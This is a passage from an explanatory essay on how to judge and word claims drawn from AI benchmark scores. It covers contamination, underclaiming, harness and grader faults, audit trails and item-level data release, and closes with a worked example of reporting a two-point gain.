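| Measure that ability and nothing else | The makers gave their own model a calculator, but did not build one into the benchmark |
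| Choose representative items | Annotators worked from varied prompts and people checked the result, but there are no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Does not apply, since the problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No secret items, and no marker text to help developers keep the problems out of training data |
| Use statistics to compare models | Reports several runs with standard deviations |
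| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Argue that the benchmark measures the ability | Compares itself with older mathematics sets, but does not explain how school problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, and that extending the result to "logical reasoning" requires further argument.

Their own account of GSM8K is too broad in one place. They write that models do significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which probably indicates contamination. As described earlier, scores fell on the new problems for some model families, but fell little or not at all for the leading models. Someone who reads only their short account could easily conclude that every model's GSM8K score was inflated.

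### Old failures and current systems

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collects cases in which researchers made the limits of language models sound worse than the evidence showed. In his best-documented case, Jia and Liang had published an experiment in 2017 in which a program added distracting sentences to the passages of the SQuAD reading test. The additions fooled the best systems of the time but not people. Later systems did much better on the two altered sets:

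| F1 score | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| First altered set | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Second altered set | 50 | 72 | 77 |

The shortfall from a perfect score halved in two years, though XLNet still lost 12 to 20 points on the altered passages. Yet Linzen (2020) cited the 2017 experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and other well-cited papers did much the same. Bowman knew of no results on this data for the best systems when he wrote, so the accurate statement would have been that nobody had tested them.

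Old results keep circulating partly because careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analyzing pretrained language models from a large NLP conference in 2021. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, from 2018. A reader of that literature would be comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one common-sense test in SuperGLUE, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

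His second case is Bender and Koller's (2020) argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition. But the argument doesn't predict how well such a system will translate or answer questions, and later papers cited it as if it did. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) used it to motivate a new training technique, although a model trained that way still learns only from text.

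The third case is the misuse of adversarial test sets, whose items people chose because a particular model failed on them. Talmor and colleagues (2020) cited results on *Adversarial NLI* as evidence that language models ignore negation. A low score on such a test set does not measure how often a model mishandles negation in ordinary text.

Bowman calls a 2018 claim of human-level translation a clear example of hype, but he thinks underclaiming also does harm. Suppose researchers tell a company that its system for screening job applicants doesn't understand language, when the company can see the system doing what the company wants. The company then has little reason to believe the same researchers when they correctly say that the system is biased. Underclaiming also wastes effort on problems that newer systems have already solved, and leaves governments and researchers less prepared for the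 effects of more capable systems, including catastrophic effects.

Bowman's argument about lost credibility is plausible, but he offers no data on how companies respond to such warnings. His examples show that underclaiming happens in respected papers, though he doesn't measure how common it is.

He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current models, and whether somebody designed the test to trick that model or one like it. He does not ask for the same with successes, because developers try to preserve successes and remove failures in the next generation of models.

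### Other reasons for underclaiming

Bowman attributes underclaiming mainly to an overreaction to hype. Critics of a draft of his paper replied that academics also underclaim in many fields without hype. Researchers with a new method want the old one to look bad, and researchers who want to work on a problem need it to be unsolved. Many also copy a customary citation without checking what the original study tested. These explanations fit some of Bowman's examples better than his own does. For instance, Jang and Lukasiewicz were presenting a remedy, so they had a reason to stress the fault.

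The Delphi paper presented a model that makes moral judgements and compared its accuracy of about 91% with GPT-3's 52%, which is close to chance. GPT-3 had received no examples of the task. With some work on the prompt and a few examples, it reached about 84%, which reduces Delphi's lead from 39 points to 7. The first comparison therefore understated GPT-3's ability and overstated Delphi's advance.

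When the motive is to make a new method look good, advice to be less afraid of hype will not help much, but reviewers can ask for a recent baseline that someone has seriously tried to run well. Bowman's three disclosures work whatever the motive.

### When a score is too low

The harness can make a benchmark score understate what a model can do. CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code behind a published scientific paper and asks it to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. In late 2025, the benchmark's makers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% (19 of 45 tasks) in their standard harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, and it scored 78% (35 of 45).

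The grader had also rejected right answers. In some tasks it penalized tiny rounding differences, and in others the instructions allowed a reading that the makers hadn't expected. The makers accepted Opus 4.5's answers in eight affected tasks and removed a ninth, whose data was no longer online. The model's score rose to 95%. Nobody had noticed these faults when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%.

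The hand-checked figure is not comparable with the rest of the leaderboard. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the official results page, gives a hand-checked figure only for Opus 4.5, and other agents may have lost points to the same faults. The new harness also did not help every model. The older Opus 4.1 solved 23 tasks in the standard harness and 19 in Claude Code, though chance could explain a difference of four.

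A common harness can also understate some models more than others. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, compares a plain command-line harness with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool:

| Model | Command-line harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The full model leads the two small ones by 12 to 13 points in the first harness, but by 3 to 4 in Codex. A report that used only the first column could be accurate about that harness and still mislead buyers about what the small models can do.

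Simple grading rules also cause problems. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark where the correct answer was "$5" and the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". In another of its examples, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers revised the benchmark. Expert-written tests have errors too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

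Sometimes a score is low because the budget was limited, even though the test works as intended. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave AI systems 68 open mathematical problems and $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Epoch AI (2026) reports that each model had one attempt and 72 hours per problem, and that people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68. Some of those 17 were solved without AI, so they do not give a corrected score. The original result still shows that GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems in one attempt at $300 each, but it does not show that AI cannot solve the rest.

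### What a flawed benchmark leaves open

Finding a shortcut or a batch of leaked answers doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. In the scheme from the first section, a measurement and some assumptions together support an inference about ability. If an assumption fails, the inference loses its support, but that isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion, just as a broken thermometer that reads 39°C doesn't show that the patient is well.

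To show that a model lacks an ability, a test has to produce different results depending on whether the model has it. HANS was such a test for the word-overlap rule, and BERT's very low scores on it showed that the BERT trained on MNLI relied on something like that rule. The scores left open whether another version of BERT could do better, and retraining soon changed the result on similar sentences.

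"The model cannot do this" is a much stronger claim than "the model did not do this". To support it, an evaluator should try several prompts and harnesses, allow a generous budget, and have someone read the failed attempts to check that the grader was right. Even then, "we could not get the model to do this" is usually more accurate.

### Audit trails and item-level answers

Readers can judge the wording of a claim only if they can see the evidence behind it. For coding benchmarks, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With each score, the publisher would report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what the publisher did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report the score on that part.

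He imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. The director doesn't learn that some tests reject working solutions, or that the model may have seen some of the fixes in training. Companies sometimes mention such problems in small print. For example, OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.5 has an asterisk beside the SWE-Bench Pro score, with a note that labs have found evidence of memorization.

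Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its internal Expert-SWE test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without disclosing what the test contains or how it was vetted. Outsiders can't check whether the 4.6-point gain is larger than chance would produce, because they don't know how many items the test has. A company could publish the number of items, the margin of error and a summary of its label audit without revealing any questions.

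The proposal is probably too strict as an absolute rule, because many small research groups couldn't pay for anything like the repair of SWE-Bench Pro. But a modest record of changes is cheap to keep. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* keeps a dated list of changes to problems, software and settings. Under a change listed in November 2025, a run now counts even if up to 2% of its samples fail to complete. Another entry records a misprint in an example problem; several models had correctly answered the misprinted version. With such a list, a reader can tell whether two scores from different months come from the same test.

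Each system's answer to every item is the most useful thing to publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing these answers by default, along with the items, test conditions and item scores. Its researchers have built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

They used it to examine a deduction task from bAbI, an older set of simple reasoning tests. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the items by which models got them right. If the task measured only deduction, the groups should not have depended on which animal was the answer. But one group consisted entirely of items with the answer "sheep", another almost entirely of "wolf", and the third almost entirely of "mouse" and "cat". The models' success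 apparently depended partly on which animals they tended to name, which a total score would not have shown. This may be because some models associated wolves with causing fear.

One objection to publishing items and answers is that it makes contamination worse. The position paper argues that a public record of test items helps developers filter them out of training data, and that publishers can hold some items back, restrict access or wait until an embargo ends. The public record helps only if developers want to filter, and word matching misses paraphrases. The limits on release are more convincing. For instance, the CORE-Bench leaderboard encrypts its agents' logs and provides a program to decrypt them, which keeps the plain text away from most automatic collection.

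Releasing the data also takes some work, but this is mostly checking and converting files, because the evaluator has already generated every answer to compute the score. Even without a shared archive, a spreadsheet with one row per item and one column per system is enough for the paired test described earlier.

### Wording a two-point gain

Return to the two systems from the first section, A with 800 correct answers out of 1,000 and B with 820. Suppose the test consists of multiple-choice questions about English Wikipedia passages, and that the checks came out like this:

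| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance | Only B is right on 50 items and only A on 30 (p = 0.03). The 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points |
| Selection | The developers ran only one version of B on the test |
| Conditions | Same harness and budget, one run each |
| Labels | Two people reviewed every item that either system had missed, and the scores use the corrected labels |
| Shortcuts | A model that sees only the options gets 450 items right. B leads by 10 items among those 450 and by 10 among the other 550 |
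| New items | None yet |
| Contamination | B's developers have not disclosed its training data |

The reviewers could skip the items that both systems got right. Both systems gave the same answer on those items, so changing a label would change both scores by the same amount and leave the lead unchanged. Wrong labels among those items could still make both scores slightly too high.

An overstated conclusion would be "B understands text better than A and sets a new standard in reading comprehension." This claims a general ability based on 1,000 questions of one format about one source. It also omits that B's true lead on such questions could be a fraction of a point, and that some of the questions may have been in B's training data.

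A report would understate the result if it said, "The difference is noise, and since the test has shortcuts, B does not really understand what it reads." A split of 50 to 30 is unlikely to be chance. B's lead was also as large on items whose options did not give the answer away, though 10 items are too few to be significant alone. A shortcut in the test also does not show that B lacks understanding.

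A better version is longer:

> On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about English Wikipedia passages, B answered 82.0% correctly and A 80.0%, a lead of 2.0 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.7). Both systems ran once in the same harness, and the developers tried only one version of B on this test. The scores use corrected labels for all items that either system had missed. The lead also appeared on questions that a model could not answer from the options alone. Nobody has repeated the runs, tested the systems on new questions or searched B's training data for the test questions.

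A one-line conclusion could read: "B led A by 2 points on [test name] (interval 0.3 to 3.7), but we have not ruled out exposure to the questions." This includes the test's name, the uncertainty, and the missing check most likely to overturn the result.

More evidence would justify stronger wording. If B kept its lead on new questions about other Wikipedia passages, the developers could write that B is better at this kind of question. To write that B is better at reading, they would need similar leads on other kinds of text and in other formats, including questions without answer options.
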